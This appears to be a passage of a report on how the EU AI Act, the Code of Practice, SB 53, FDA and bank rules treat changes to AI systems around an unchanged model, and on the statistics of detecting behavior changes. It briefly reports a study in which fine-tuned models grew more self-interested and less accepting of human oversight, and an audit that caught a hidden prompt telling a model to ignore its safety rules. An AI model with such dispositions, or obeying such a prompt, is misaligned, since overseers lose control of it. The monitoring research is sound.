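The EU AI Act can require a new assessment when somebody adds a tool to an approved AI system, revises its prompt or gives it new documents, even if the model's weights stay the same. It almost certainly does not require one when an outside web page changes, however much that alters the system's behavior. Few rules mention prompts, tools or documents, so whether a change counts usually depends on how a regulator reads a broad phrase such as "substantial modification". The EU's voluntary code for the most advanced models goes further and calls for developers to check whether their safety argument still holds, whatever has changed.

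### Four test changes

The AI Act's strictest requirements apply to *high-risk* systems. Some are regulated products, or safety components of such products, that need an outside safety assessment. Others serve purposes the Act lists in eight areas, including employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The online shop's refund agent probably falls outside both groups, so a change to it would trigger the high-risk rules only if it gave the agent a high-risk purpose.

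Suppose the shop also buys an agent that ranks job applicants, which is a listed purpose. The Act calls the vendor the agent's *provider* and the shop its *deployer*. After the purchase, four things change:

- **Added tool:** The shop connects a tool that looks up applicants on a professional networking site.
- **Revised prompt:** The shop adds a line telling the agent to favor people who can start within two weeks.
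- **New corpus:** The shop uploads performance reviews of its current staff, so that the agent can compare applicants with them.
- **Changed web page:** A trade association edits its public list of recognized certificates, which the agent consults.

Each of these could change who gets an interview.

### The definition of a substantial modification

Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the European Commission's research service, quote the definition in Article 3(23) of the Act. A *substantial modification* is a change to an AI system that meets three conditions:

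1. It happens after the system has gone on the market or into service.
2. It was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment", the provider's original check that the system meets the Act's requirements.
3. It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it modifies the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems cover risk management, data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. A change outside the model's weights can affect several of these. Recital 128, which is explanatory and not binding, gives a "change of operating system or software architecture" as an example of a change that may affect compliance, and neither alters the weights.

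A substantially modified system legally counts as new and needs a new conformity assessment. If the shop makes the modification itself, it replaces the vendor as provider and takes on all the duties of that role. The assessment may take less work than this suggests, because Schnurr points out that under the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, a company does not have to repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect.

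The hardest word to interpret in the definition is "affected". Pacchiardi and colleagues take it to mean, broadly, that the system fails to comply. Schnurr also includes changes that alter how well the system meets the requirements. Suppose the vendor has declared that the hiring agent agrees with expert recruiters at least 85% of the time, and a new prompt lowers the rate from 92% to 87%. The agent still meets its declared accuracy, so the shop can keep using it under the narrow reading, but the agent may need a new assessment under the wide one. Recital 128 favors the wide reading because it covers any change that "may affect" compliance, but the binding article does not contain the word "may".

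The Blue Guide suggests a position between the two. As Schnurr summarizes it, a modification is substantial if it requires new protective measures because it takes a product outside its original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk. The shop would then have to ask whether the drop to 87% puts applicants at greater risk, for example because the errors fall mostly on one group.

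Draft Commission guidance on a neighboring law, the Cyber Resilience Act, applies a similar test to software updates, based on whether an update opens new routes of attack or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. By that test, a tool that let the hiring agent email anyone would probably count, since an attacker could use it to extract applicants' data, but a prompt that only shortened the agent's comments would not. The guidance covers only cybersecurity, so it offers a model for deciding which changes count under the AI Act but does not settle the question.

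### Applying the definition to the four changes

Schnurr proposes that official guidance sort changes into four groups by where they occur: changes to the model, such as fine-tuning; to safeguards; to human oversight and responsibilities; and to the system around the model. The last group includes external tools, additional data sources, agent harnesses and "revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities". A change in any of these groups could affect compliance, but Schnurr does not suggest that every such change is substantial.

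The added networking tool is the clearest case. According to Schnurr, new functions that let a system use external tools and act more autonomously are an example of a change that can affect compliance. The tool probably counts as a change if the vendor did not foresee it, because it brings in personal data of unknown accuracy that the vendor never tested.

The revised prompt is harder to classify. The two-week rule gives the system no new capability, so it falls outside Schnurr's wording, but it could still disadvantage people who have to give long notice or arrange childcare. Schnurr describes a similar case in which a company uses vendor-provided settings to adjust a hiring system's scoring weights and lower the cut-off for its shortlist. The risks may change even though the code and training data stay the same. Schnurr treats this as an open question for future guidance.

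The closest case to the new corpus is a retailer that bought a system to screen outside applicants for entry-level jobs. Its staff reconfigure the system to evaluate current employees for promotion, feed it performance reviews and attendance records, and add video analysis. Schnurr thinks this is probably a substantial modification if the original assessment did not anticipate it. But the retailer has changed the system's purpose as well as its data. The shop in the invented example still ranks only outside applicants, so its case depends on whether the new documents affect accuracy or bias.

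The edit to the web page would not meet the definition, for two reasons. The trade association changed its own page, which is hard to call "a change to an AI system". And a vendor that lets its agent read live pages must foresee that they will change. A regulator is unlikely to accept that the page becomes part of the system once the agent relies on it, because the definition would then cover every edit to every page the agent might read.

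### Changes the provider foresaw

A provider can avoid later reassessments by foreseeing more changes in the initial assessment, whose scope Schnurr calls a strategic choice. The shop's first upload is unforeseen if the vendor assesses the hiring agent only with the documents it ships. If the vendor assesses the agent for use with any customer's personnel files, the upload is foreseen and cannot be a substantial modification. The broader assessment is more work for the vendor before the sale but saves its customers work afterwards.

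Article 43(4) has a more specific exemption for systems that "continue to learn" after they go on the market. Changes to such a system and its performance do not count as a substantial modification if the provider "pre-determined" them in the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128 describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". An agent that writes its own memory notes arguably does this, even with fixed weights. A corpus that staff edit by hand does not adapt automatically, so the shop would have to rely on the general wording "foreseen or planned" in Article 3(23).

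The general wording of Article 3(23) is looser than Article 43(4), which requires a provider to determine the change in advance. The recital adds that the provider must have assessed it. Under Article 3(23), a vendor might argue that one sentence in its file, such as "customers may upload their own documents", is enough. Schnurr would hold providers of learning systems to a stricter standard, under which changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment. If that standard were applied to the hiring agent, the vendor would have to state which kinds of document it tested and how far the rankings may move.

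It is doubtful that anyone can set such limits reliably. Pacchiardi and colleagues knew of no technique for calculating in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning might change a model's behavior, and they were skeptical that one would appear soon. Their argument concerns changes to the weights, but the experiments described earlier give similar reason for caution about prompts and harnesses, since the same change improved some models and made others worse. A provider may therefore expect customers to edit the prompt but be unable to predict the effects.

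For most of the listed purposes, including hiring, the Act also lets the provider do the conformity assessment itself. The provider therefore decides how much future change to plan for in the assessment. No outside body has to agree before the sale, though an authority can challenge the decision later.

The definition refers to "a change" and does not mention small changes that add up, as the rise in sulfur did at the Richmond refinery. Schnurr suggests that the EU's AI Office, which oversees parts of the Act, could require a periodic check of whether a series of minor updates adds up to a substantial modification. Schnurr notes that this would also add to companies' compliance work.

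The Act also does not make clear who should reassess a combination of AI systems when an update to one makes another worse. In Schnurr's hypothetical hospital, described earlier, the vendor of the risk-scoring system had declared its recalibration in advance, so the update is probably not a substantial modification. The update made the ward-alert system worse, but nobody had modified that system. Every vendor may therefore have followed the rules on modifications.

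### What suppliers have to tell the provider

Many external changes begin with a supplier, such as the owner of a tool. Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with third parties that supply its models, tools, services or components. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which amended the Act in July 2026, makes breaches of this duty subject to fines.

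The article does not expressly require suppliers to give notice of changes. A careful provider could demand notice in the contract, arguing that it needs this to stay compliant. The duty also does not apply to suppliers who publish tools under a free and open-source license, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. Many of the tool servers that agents connect to are open-source projects, so a provider that depends on one may have no contract requiring notice of updates.

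The original provider may also not learn that its system has been changed. Schnurr finds no direct duty on a company that modifies a high-risk system to tell the original provider. But once that company becomes the new provider, the original provider has to cooperate with it. Under the European Union's amendments, this can include handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. The original provider is exempt from these duties if it clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

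A third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. If a tool counts as part of the system, a literal reading of this rule might make a company the legal provider of an AI product it doesn't know about, because it switched the amounts its service returns from cents to dollars. It makes more sense to treat the company as a supplier under Article 25(4), but then it is unclear who, if anyone, has made the modification.

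### Monitoring after the sale

Article 72 partly covers cases like the edited web page. It requires providers to collect and analyze data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its lifetime, so that they can evaluate whether it still complies. Where relevant, they must also analyze how it interacts with other AI systems, which is the problem in Schnurr's hospital. The duty applies even if no one has changed anything. If the trade association's edit makes the hiring agent reject qualified people, the vendor is supposed to find out and correct the problem.

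The vendor may not find out about an edited page, because one edit might affect only a few dozen applicants at one customer and barely change average accuracy. The Act leaves the details to a monitoring plan that each provider writes. The Commission must publish guidance on these plans, including a template, by 2 September 2027. Until then, providers have little official help in deciding whether to track the documents and tools around a system or only its results.

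When the AI Office investigates a company, the company can offer binding commitments to end the case. The Office may reopen the case if there has been "a material change in any of the facts" behind its decision, which could include a changed corpus or a newly discovered attack. This power resembles the duty in EU chemical-plant law to review a safety report when new facts emerge, but the Office may choose not to use it, and it applies only to companies that have already been under investigation.

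### When the EU duties begin

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The delay was partly due to late technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that European standards bodies had missed two deadlines and had published only one of the standards, on quality management.

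For systems already on the market when the duties begin, the Act will apply only if they undergo "significant changes in their designs" from that date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. According to another recital, this phrase means essentially the same as a substantial modification. If the vendor sells the shop's hiring agent in 2026, the agent could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for years, even if its corpus and the web pages it reads change completely.

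Older systems also lack the baseline that the definition relies on. A vendor that sold its agent before the rules applied may never have done a conformity assessment, so there is no official record of which changes it foresaw. The vendor could argue that it always planned to add tools, and a regulator would have to check that claim against contracts and design documents.

The Commission planned to publish guidelines on substantial modification during 2026, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. In June, Schnurr still described them as forthcoming. The draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026, more than three months late, cover only which systems are high-risk (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*). The law firm Mayer Brown's (2026) list of guidance available at the end of July included nothing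 on substantial modification. Companies planning for 2027 were therefore still working from the definition, the recitals and comparisons with other product laws.

Such guidelines could resemble the EU's for medical devices. Schnurr describes guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group that gives examples of significant and non-significant software changes and a flowchart for deciding which kind a change is. Similar lists for AI systems would help most with changes to prompts and corpora, where the definition gives the least guidance.

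### General-purpose models and the EU Code of Practice

The AI Act has separate rules for *general-purpose* models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their own products. A company that modifies somebody else's model can become the provider of a new one. The Future of Life Institute's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* reports that the Commission decides this using fairly high thresholds for the computing power the company uses in training, and that few companies are expected to reach them. Adding a tool, editing a prompt, uploading documents and reading a changed web page involve no training, so none of them would reach the threshold.

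A threshold based on behavior could give different answers. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose comparing a modified model directly with the original, by its overall abilities or by its answers to individual questions. They do not settle how much of the surrounding system the comparison should include. They also conclude that there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a distinct one, which makes the threshold a policy decision.

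Developers of the most advanced models can follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to meet the Act's requirements on *systemic risk*, meaning large-scale harm that such models could cause. The Code's chairs drafted the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. Before releasing a model, a company that signs the Code gives the AI Office a Model Report, similar to a safety case, explaining why the model's systemic risks are acceptable.

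The company must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification "has been materially undermined". The chapter gives five examples of such grounds:

- A condition that the company itself had listed as one that would defeat the justification has come about.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or *affordances* (what its surroundings allow it to do) have changed materially, for instance through further training, "access to additional tools" or more computing power at the time of use.
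- The model's use, or its integration into AI systems, has changed materially.
- A serious incident or near miss has occurred, involving this model or a similar one.
- New developments have undermined the company's tests or suggest that its risk assessment was materially wrong.

This trigger is broader than a substantial modification because it concerns the justification, so it covers changes the company did not make and discoveries about a model that has not changed. The list of conditions that would defeat the justification works like an operating envelope, except that the company must state in advance where its own argument would fail.

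Of the four test changes, the chapter names only the added tool. A revised prompt counts if it materially changes the model's tendencies. The company has to include its system prompt in the report, so revising the prompt can make the report out of date, but that alone does not trigger an update. A new corpus could count as a change in the model's use or integration. A web page would matter only in unusual cases, such as when it published a working attack on the model's safeguards.

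The example about computing power covers only increases. But in the long-context tests described earlier, a model was much less safe at low reasoning effort than at high. A company that lowered the default effort would have to recognize on its own, without guidance from the example, that this changed the model's tendencies.

The deadline for the update depends on whether a deliberate change to a model triggered it. If so, the company must finish a full risk assessment and the new report before it releases the change. Otherwise, it has a reasonable time after learning of the problem. Connecting a new tool to a model is deliberate, but it is debatable whether this is a change "to a model", since the weights stay the same. The stricter deadline makes sense only if it counts as one, because the chapter lists new tools among the ways a model's affordances can change.

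The company must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip this if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe. After release, the company must keep monitoring the model, including in its own products. A developer that runs a coding agent on its own model would therefore have to monitor the effects of changes to the agent's harness.

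The Code applies only to models, not to AI systems, although companies are supposed to consider the software into which others may foreseeably integrate a model. It also covers only systemic risks. If the refund agent pays a customer a hundred times too much, the model's developer has no reason to update its report, because the risk of large-scale harm hasn't changed.

### California's law and developers' own frameworks

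California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law does not define "substantially modified", but large developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough to require a new report.

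The law is triggered by a new version of the model, so a changed web page would not count. A new tool or prompt would count only if the developer's own criteria included changes to the system around the model. Two developers could treat the same new tool differently and both follow the law, although anyone can read and compare their frameworks.

Developers wrote safety frameworks before any law required them, and revise them often. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covered significant changes in how the company deployed an existing model, such as releasing its weights or adding significant new features, if the earlier safety reports no longer reasonably applied as a result. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 called for a full assessment after a fourfold rise in *effective compute* (training computation adjusted for better algorithms), or after six months' worth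 of improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities.

A powerful new tool could have triggered OpenAI's rule immediately. Anthropic's rule would have counted a better harness toward the six months, so it at least allowed for changes that accumulate, which the AI Act's definition does not. Neither company's rule was aimed at changes in outside documents.

### Medical devices in the United States

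The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed system for changes that a company plans in advance. The maker of a typical medical device needs a new clearance for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or for a major change to its intended use. The word "could" makes this rule closer to Recital 128 than to Article 3(23), because it applies even without evidence of harm.

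Since 2022, US law has let makers submit a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the maker can carry out the changes in it without a new submission each time. The FDA's guidance for AI devices, which it finalized in December 2024, recommends that a plan contain three parts:

1. A description of the specific changes the maker intends to make.
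2. A protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, including the results a change must achieve.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together.

The London breast-screening study described earlier shows where such a plan could help. A US maker that expected its thresholds to go out of date could describe in advance how it would reset them at a new clinic, which scans it would use, and how many cancers the adjusted model must still detect. It could then release the new thresholds under the plan, but only if they met those criteria.

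This is stricter than the AI Act's wording in two ways. The FDA reviews the plan before the maker can rely on it, whereas many providers of high-risk AI systems assess their own compliance. The maker must also specify how it will test each change, so a general statement that customers may add documents would not be enough. A plan could cover a new tool, prompt or corpus if the maker described it precisely enough and the device remained within its intended use.

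A plan authorizes changes by the maker, but it does not cover changes in the patients, such as those that disrupted the sepsis alerts when COVID-19 arrived in 2020. In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure AI devices' performance in real use, including declines that follow changes in patients, clinical practice or input data. The request created no new duties. Makers must already report certain malfunctions and serious injuries, but a gradual loss of accuracy may not produce a distinct event to report.

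### Models in US banks

US bank regulators took a broader view of change in SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on *model risk*, the risk of losses from faulty or misused models. The guidance defined a model as having three components: one that supplies data and assumptions, one that processes them, and one that turns the results into useful business information. A bank that replaced the data source for its credit model had therefore changed part of the model, even if the formula stayed the same.

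Under the guidance, banks were expected to validate material changes before using them and to monitor whether "changes in products, exposures, activities, clients, or market conditions" required adjusting or replacing a model. The AI Act's definition of a substantial modification does not cover these changes in the outside world. Banks also had to check that their internal and external data remained accurate and complete, and to review each model at least once a year.

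Such checks are practical for a model with a few known inputs, but not for an agent that searches the web. The guidance also left banks to judge which changes were material. One bank might have seen the shop's two-week rule as a minor wording change, while another might have seen it as a new assumption.

### How the rules treat the four changes

The table shows how the rules apply to an added tool, a revised prompt, a new corpus and a changed web page. The EU high-risk rows cover the hiring agent from the dates the duties apply. The FDA row covers the same kinds of change to a medical device instead.

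| Rule | Added tool | Revised prompt | New corpus | Changed web page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, "substantial modification" | Likely, if unforeseen | Possible, if unforeseen and it affects compliance | Possible, and likely if the purpose changes too | No, on an ordinary reading |
| AI Act, monitoring after the sale | Provider must watch for effects on compliance | Same | Same | Same |
| AI Act, modified general-purpose models | No | No | No | No |
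| EU Code of Practice, justification "materially undermined" | Yes, if material; tools are a named example | If it materially changes the model's tendencies | If it materially changes the model's use or integration | Rarely, for example if it reveals a serious flaw |
| California's SB 53, "substantially modified" | Depends on the developer's criteria | Depends on the developer's criteria | Unlikely | No |
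| FDA, "could significantly affect" safety or effectiveness | Yes, if it meets this test and no authorized plan covers it | Same | Same | Probably not, unless the maker changes the device in response |

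## Detecting a behavior change when the model is unchanged

A duty to monitor a system or reassess it after a change helps only if somebody notices the change. A company can record every component, freeze the ones it controls, rerun tests after each known change and on a schedule, and monitor the live system. Each step misses changes that another can detect. Testing also takes many runs because an agent's results vary by chance. Reliably detecting a fall in success rate from 80% to 77% takes about 2,940 tasks per version, though comparing both versions on the same tasks can reduce that to several hundred.

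### The procedure

The online shop starts with an inventory of what its refund agent depends on. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for testing agents, defines an agent as its prompt, tools, model (including settings) and control logic. The shop's inventory also needs the corpus, the search index, the software packages and the websites the agent may read. For each item, the shop records a version number or a *hash*, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if the file is edited. It should also save what each tool returned during a test, because the same call may return something else next month. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), current testing frameworks offer only limited support for controlling, replaying or logging the random parts of a run.

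Next, the shop freezes what it can, such as the model identifier, the prompts, the settings and a copy of the corpus. It then runs a fixed set of tests after every known change, and also every night or every week to catch unannounced changes. It also tracks measures from the live system, such as refunds per day, the average refund, tool errors, complaints and the share of decisions that staff overturn.

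| Step | External changes it can reveal | External changes it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Edits to prompts, settings, documents and tool descriptions | Edits to a hosted tool's code or the provider's servers |
| Freezing | None, but it stops edits to the frozen parts from taking effect | Everything the company does not control |
| Tests after a known change | Effects of that change on the tested tasks | Unannounced changes and effects on other tasks |
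| Scheduled tests | Unannounced changes to the model service, tools and live web pages | Faults that need unusual conditions, and changes in customers |
| Live indicators | Changes in customers and the outside world, and large effects of any other change | Small or rare effects, and errors that nobody reports |

Scheduled tests find a problem only if they recreate the conditions that cause it. Anthropic's tests missed the March fault in Claude Code because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Live indicators cover every condition that customers encounter but rarely identify a cause. *You've Changed* (2025), for example, proposes detecting a changed model from features of its text, such as word count and the share of long words. In live use, these features could also shift because customers are asking different questions.

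### How many runs a test needs

Suppose the shop tests the old version of its agent on *n* tasks and the new version on *n* other tasks. If the true success rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of tasks it needs is:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here *α* is the chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The *power*, 1 − *β*, is the chance of detecting a real difference of the given size. The *z* values come from the normal distribution and are 1.96 for a 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 for 80% power. For a fall from 80% to 77%:

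$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.16+0.1771)}{0.03^2} \approx 2{,}940$$

The difference is squared, so detecting a fall half as large takes about four times as many tasks.

Detecting a change in rare failures takes far more runs. If a change makes the agent pay forbidden refunds in 2 of every 1,000 conversations instead of 1, the failure rate has doubled, but the difference is only 0.001. The formula gives about 23,500 runs per version. A smaller test can still set an upper limit on the failure rate. If 3,000 runs produce no failures, the shop can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

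The cost depends heavily on the agent. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex run with a frontier model costs $5 to $15, so 23,500 runs would cost $118,000 to $353,000. But the 7,605 runs in Bhardwaj's experiments cost $227, or about 3 cents each.

### Why the same tasks should go to both versions

Testing both versions on the same tasks reduces the number, because neither version can get an easier set by luck. Only tasks whose result differs between the versions matter. If *b* is the share of tasks that succeed before the change and fail after it, and *c* is the share that do the reverse, the success rate falls by *b* − *c* and the formula becomes:

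$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,[\,b+c-(b-c)^2\,]}{(b-c)^2}$$

The table applies it to the same three-point fall.

| Tasks lost (*b*) | Tasks gained (*c*) | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | about 600 |
| 10% | 7% | about 1,475 |
| 18.4% | 15.4% | about 2,940 |

In the last row, a task's result with one version is unrelated to its result with the other, so pairing doesn't reduce the number needed. For the rare refund failure, pairing can reduce the number to about 7,800, but only if every conversation that failed before the change fails again after it.

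The saving also depends on how much results vary when nothing has changed. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, Kaplan (2026) ran a small model twice on 40 hard mathematics and programming problems, and the outcomes matched on only 31. Running each task several times and averaging the results removes much of this noise. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calculated the smallest difference between two typical models that HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, can detect. That difference was 11 points with unpaired results, 8 with paired results, and 2 to 4 with paired results averaged over many runs.

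Lowering the temperature would also make results more repeatable, but Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against it because it changes the behavior under test. Miller also warns against treating related questions, such as ten rewordings of one refund request, as independent. On one reading test, accounting for related questions tripled the margin of error.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) recommends McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks whose result changed. Suppose the pass rate on 1,000 tasks falls from 80% to 78% because the new version fails 40 tasks that the old one passed and passes 20 that the old one failed. If the two versions were equally good, at least 40 of the 60 changed results would be new failures only 0.7% of the time. Comparing only the two pass rates would give a probability of about 14% for a fall this large.

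A test that is too small can miss a real difference between versions, so a non-significant result does not establish that they are equally good. Kaplan chooses the largest acceptable difference in advance and calls two versions equivalent only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit. Kaplan also compares two sets of answers from the unchanged system. If the test finds a difference between them, the test itself may be faulty.

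An overall score can also hide a change. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned two small models on harmful medical advice. In a preliminary run, the overall score across seven traits did not change, although the models had become more self-interested and less accepting of human oversight. One model, which could reason before answering, gave normal answers with reasoning on even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as that share grew. Fine-tuning had changed the weights, but if a company later switched off reasoning to save money, the harm would appear without any further change to them. Tests should therefore cover every reasoning setting the company might use.

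### False alarms from repeated tests

If nothing has changed and a company runs *m* independent tests, each with false-alarm rate *α*, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

$$1-(1-\alpha)^m$$

A company that runs a weekly test at the 5% level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm over a year, and can expect between two and three. If it tracks ten separate measures every week, it can expect 26.

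The simplest correction divides *α* by the number of tests. For 52 weekly tests, the significance level drops from 5% to about 0.1%, and the number of unpaired tasks needed to detect the three-point fall rises from 2,940 to about 6,400 per version. Such corrections can change conclusions. When *evalci* (2026) applied one to a public comparison of models, a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant.

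Another option is to repeat the test after each alarm. An unchanged system fails two independent tests in a row 0.25% of the time, but two tests with 80% power both detect a real three-point fall only 64% of the time.

Some methods are designed for repeated checks. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) describes one that keeps the overall false-alarm rate below a chosen limit however often the tester looks at the results. The tester can also set a tolerance so that trivial shifts don't raise an alarm. Bhardwaj uses a method that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough, which reduced the number of runs by 78% in three test scenarios. The method can also return "inconclusive", which is more accurate than a pass when the tester can do only 50 runs.

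### Silent changes behind a provider's interface

Researchers have developed much cheaper tests for unannounced changes at a model provider. These tests check whether the model's outputs have changed at all, not whether they got better or worse.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends a model the single letter "x" and requests one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These vary slightly between requests because of rounding, so the method compares averages over many requests. When tested on 290 slightly altered copies of five models, it distinguished the copies from the originals with an AUC (the ranking measure described earlier) of 0.915. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for repeatedly asking 100 algebra questions, which had an AUC of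 0.878.

The researchers then monitored 189 *endpoints*, each a particular model at a particular provider, for more than four months. At the 5% level, the roughly 375,000 hourly comparisons would have produced about 19,000 false alarms, so the researchers reported a change only if the reading was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and large in absolute terms. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. No provider confirmed any of the changes the researchers asked about, so the false-alarm rate in real use is unknown.

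Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on a large marketplace return log probabilities. Their method, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, needs only the output text. It uses prompts for which a model's top two first tokens are almost tied, so that even at temperature 0 the model sometimes starts with one and sometimes with the other. A tiny change in the model breaks the tie, and the model stops producing one of the two tokens. With five such prompts and three answers to each, the method had an AUC of 0.9, and hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year.

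Three answers to one prompt would be too few to tell whether a model's behavior has changed. If two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model gives the same one all three times with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%. With ten answers, the probability falls to 0.2%. The researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight shifts that lasted at least four days, the minimum they counted. One matched a provider's public notice that it had replaced the model with a different one.

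Both teams measured accuracy on models with altered weights, so the AUC figures may not hold for external changes. The methods should also react to a new system prompt or a new type of chip, but they cannot identify which one changed. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) offers some direct evidence on external changes. Its test reliably detected a hidden system prompt with instructions to ignore the model's safety rules, but it missed 8-bit copies of two models.

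*API-TAIL*, the audit for secretly substituted models described earlier, has nearly the opposite aim: it deliberately ignores ordinary differences in temperature, word penalties and default prompts, so it would miss many external changes. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% at each of 26 endpoints that had not substituted the model. When its developers required two earlier methods, including the rank-based test, to tolerate the same differences, neither could detect a host that answered 10% of requests with another model.

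The two kinds of test could be used together on an open-weight model. If log probabilities shift but the substitution audit detects no substitution, the provider more likely changed something outside the model, though the audit misses some substitutions. Neither test would detect a change in the shop's own tools or documents.

### Rerunning benchmarks in a common harness

A test score may fall because the model changed or because its surroundings did. Zhu and colleagues, who ran the tea-billionaire comparison described earlier, argue that researchers should compare models only in the same harness and environment. They would fix the inference settings, general instructions, memory format, handling of tool calls and test environment. Each score would carry the version number of this setup, and researchers would not directly compare scores from different versions. One reason is that the amount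 of help models get varies widely between harnesses. One harness they examined has a prompt of about 200 words, while another has a prompt of more than 2,000 words that includes worked examples and a planning procedure.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UniACE*, reran seven agent benchmarks in a common harness while keeping each benchmark's tasks and success criteria. Scores moved in both directions:

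| Model and test | Original harness | Common harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, database tasks | 36.7% | 63.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, retail service (τ²-bench) | 81.1% | 45.6% |
| GPT-4o, retail service (τ-bench) | 61.2% | 28.7% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, retail service (τ-bench) | 20.0% | 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, safe behavior | 37.3% | 22.9% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo gained on database tasks largely because the original harness had often failed to read the model's commands. It also overtook GPT-4o on τ-bench. Qwen's safety score seems to have fallen because the common harness carried out more of the model's tool calls, including unsafe ones that a formatting error might previously have stopped. The original score may therefore have counted failed unsafe calls as safe behavior.

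These gaps probably reflect more than the effect of the harness, because the original scores come from the benchmarks' own reports, whose step limits, temperatures and judging models may have differed. A common harness can also favor some models over others. GPT-4o's wordier output seems to have worked badly in this one, and another common harness might restore the original ranking. The shop should therefore test its agent in the harness it uses, and keep a fixed reference harness to check whether the model service has changed.

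### Live web pages and frozen copies

The *UniACE* experiments also compared live web access with saved copies of web pages, using the same harness for both.

| Model and test | Live web | Frozen copies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, web search | 24.5% | 59.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, web search | 71.0% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, research | 26.3% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, research | 30.6% | 68.3% |

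All four models did better with the frozen copies than on the live web, where some pages had disappeared, some sites blocked automated visitors, and advertisements filled the context. But Zhu and colleagues warn that the gap does not measure the effect of a changing web. They built the frozen collection from the benchmarks' official reference pages and checked it by hand, so the agent had less irrelevant text to search through. On the web-search test, Qwen read 16,900 tokens per task with the frozen copies and 126,900 on the live web. Measuring the effect of change alone would require saved copies from two dates, in the same format and with the same search method.

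Individual runs show why the two kinds of test can disagree. One question in the earlier paper by Zhu and colleagues required the name of a British school's current headmaster. With saved pages, the agent found it in eight steps. On the live web, the school's site refused every request, and the agent used up its 20 steps without answering. Another question depended on the hometown of the fighter Jon Jones. The saved pages pointed to Rochester, the city the expected answer was based on, but Endicott, where Jones went to school, came first in the live search. The agent then looked for the spouse of Endicott's mayor instead of Rochester's. Endicott was a reasonable choice, so the low score partly reflects an ambiguous question.

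Zhu and colleagues regard such cases as measurement errors, which makes sense when comparing models. They accept that a frozen environment is less realistic and liken it to a written exam, which is fairer to candidates than judging them on different jobs. But a company that has deployed an agent needs to know about such cases, because the agent's users get no answer if the school's site blocks it.

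Frozen tests can also give false reassurance. If the shop tests its agent with recorded replies from the refund service, the agent will still pass after the payment company switches from cents to dollars, because the recordings were made before the switch. The test questions also become outdated as customers and their requests change.

Running both kinds of test helps the shop locate a problem:

- If only the live score falls, the likely cause is a tool, a document or a web page.
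- If both scores fall and the inventory shows no edits, the likely cause is the model provider.
- If neither falls but complaints rise, the shop should suspect a change in its customers or a gap in its tests.

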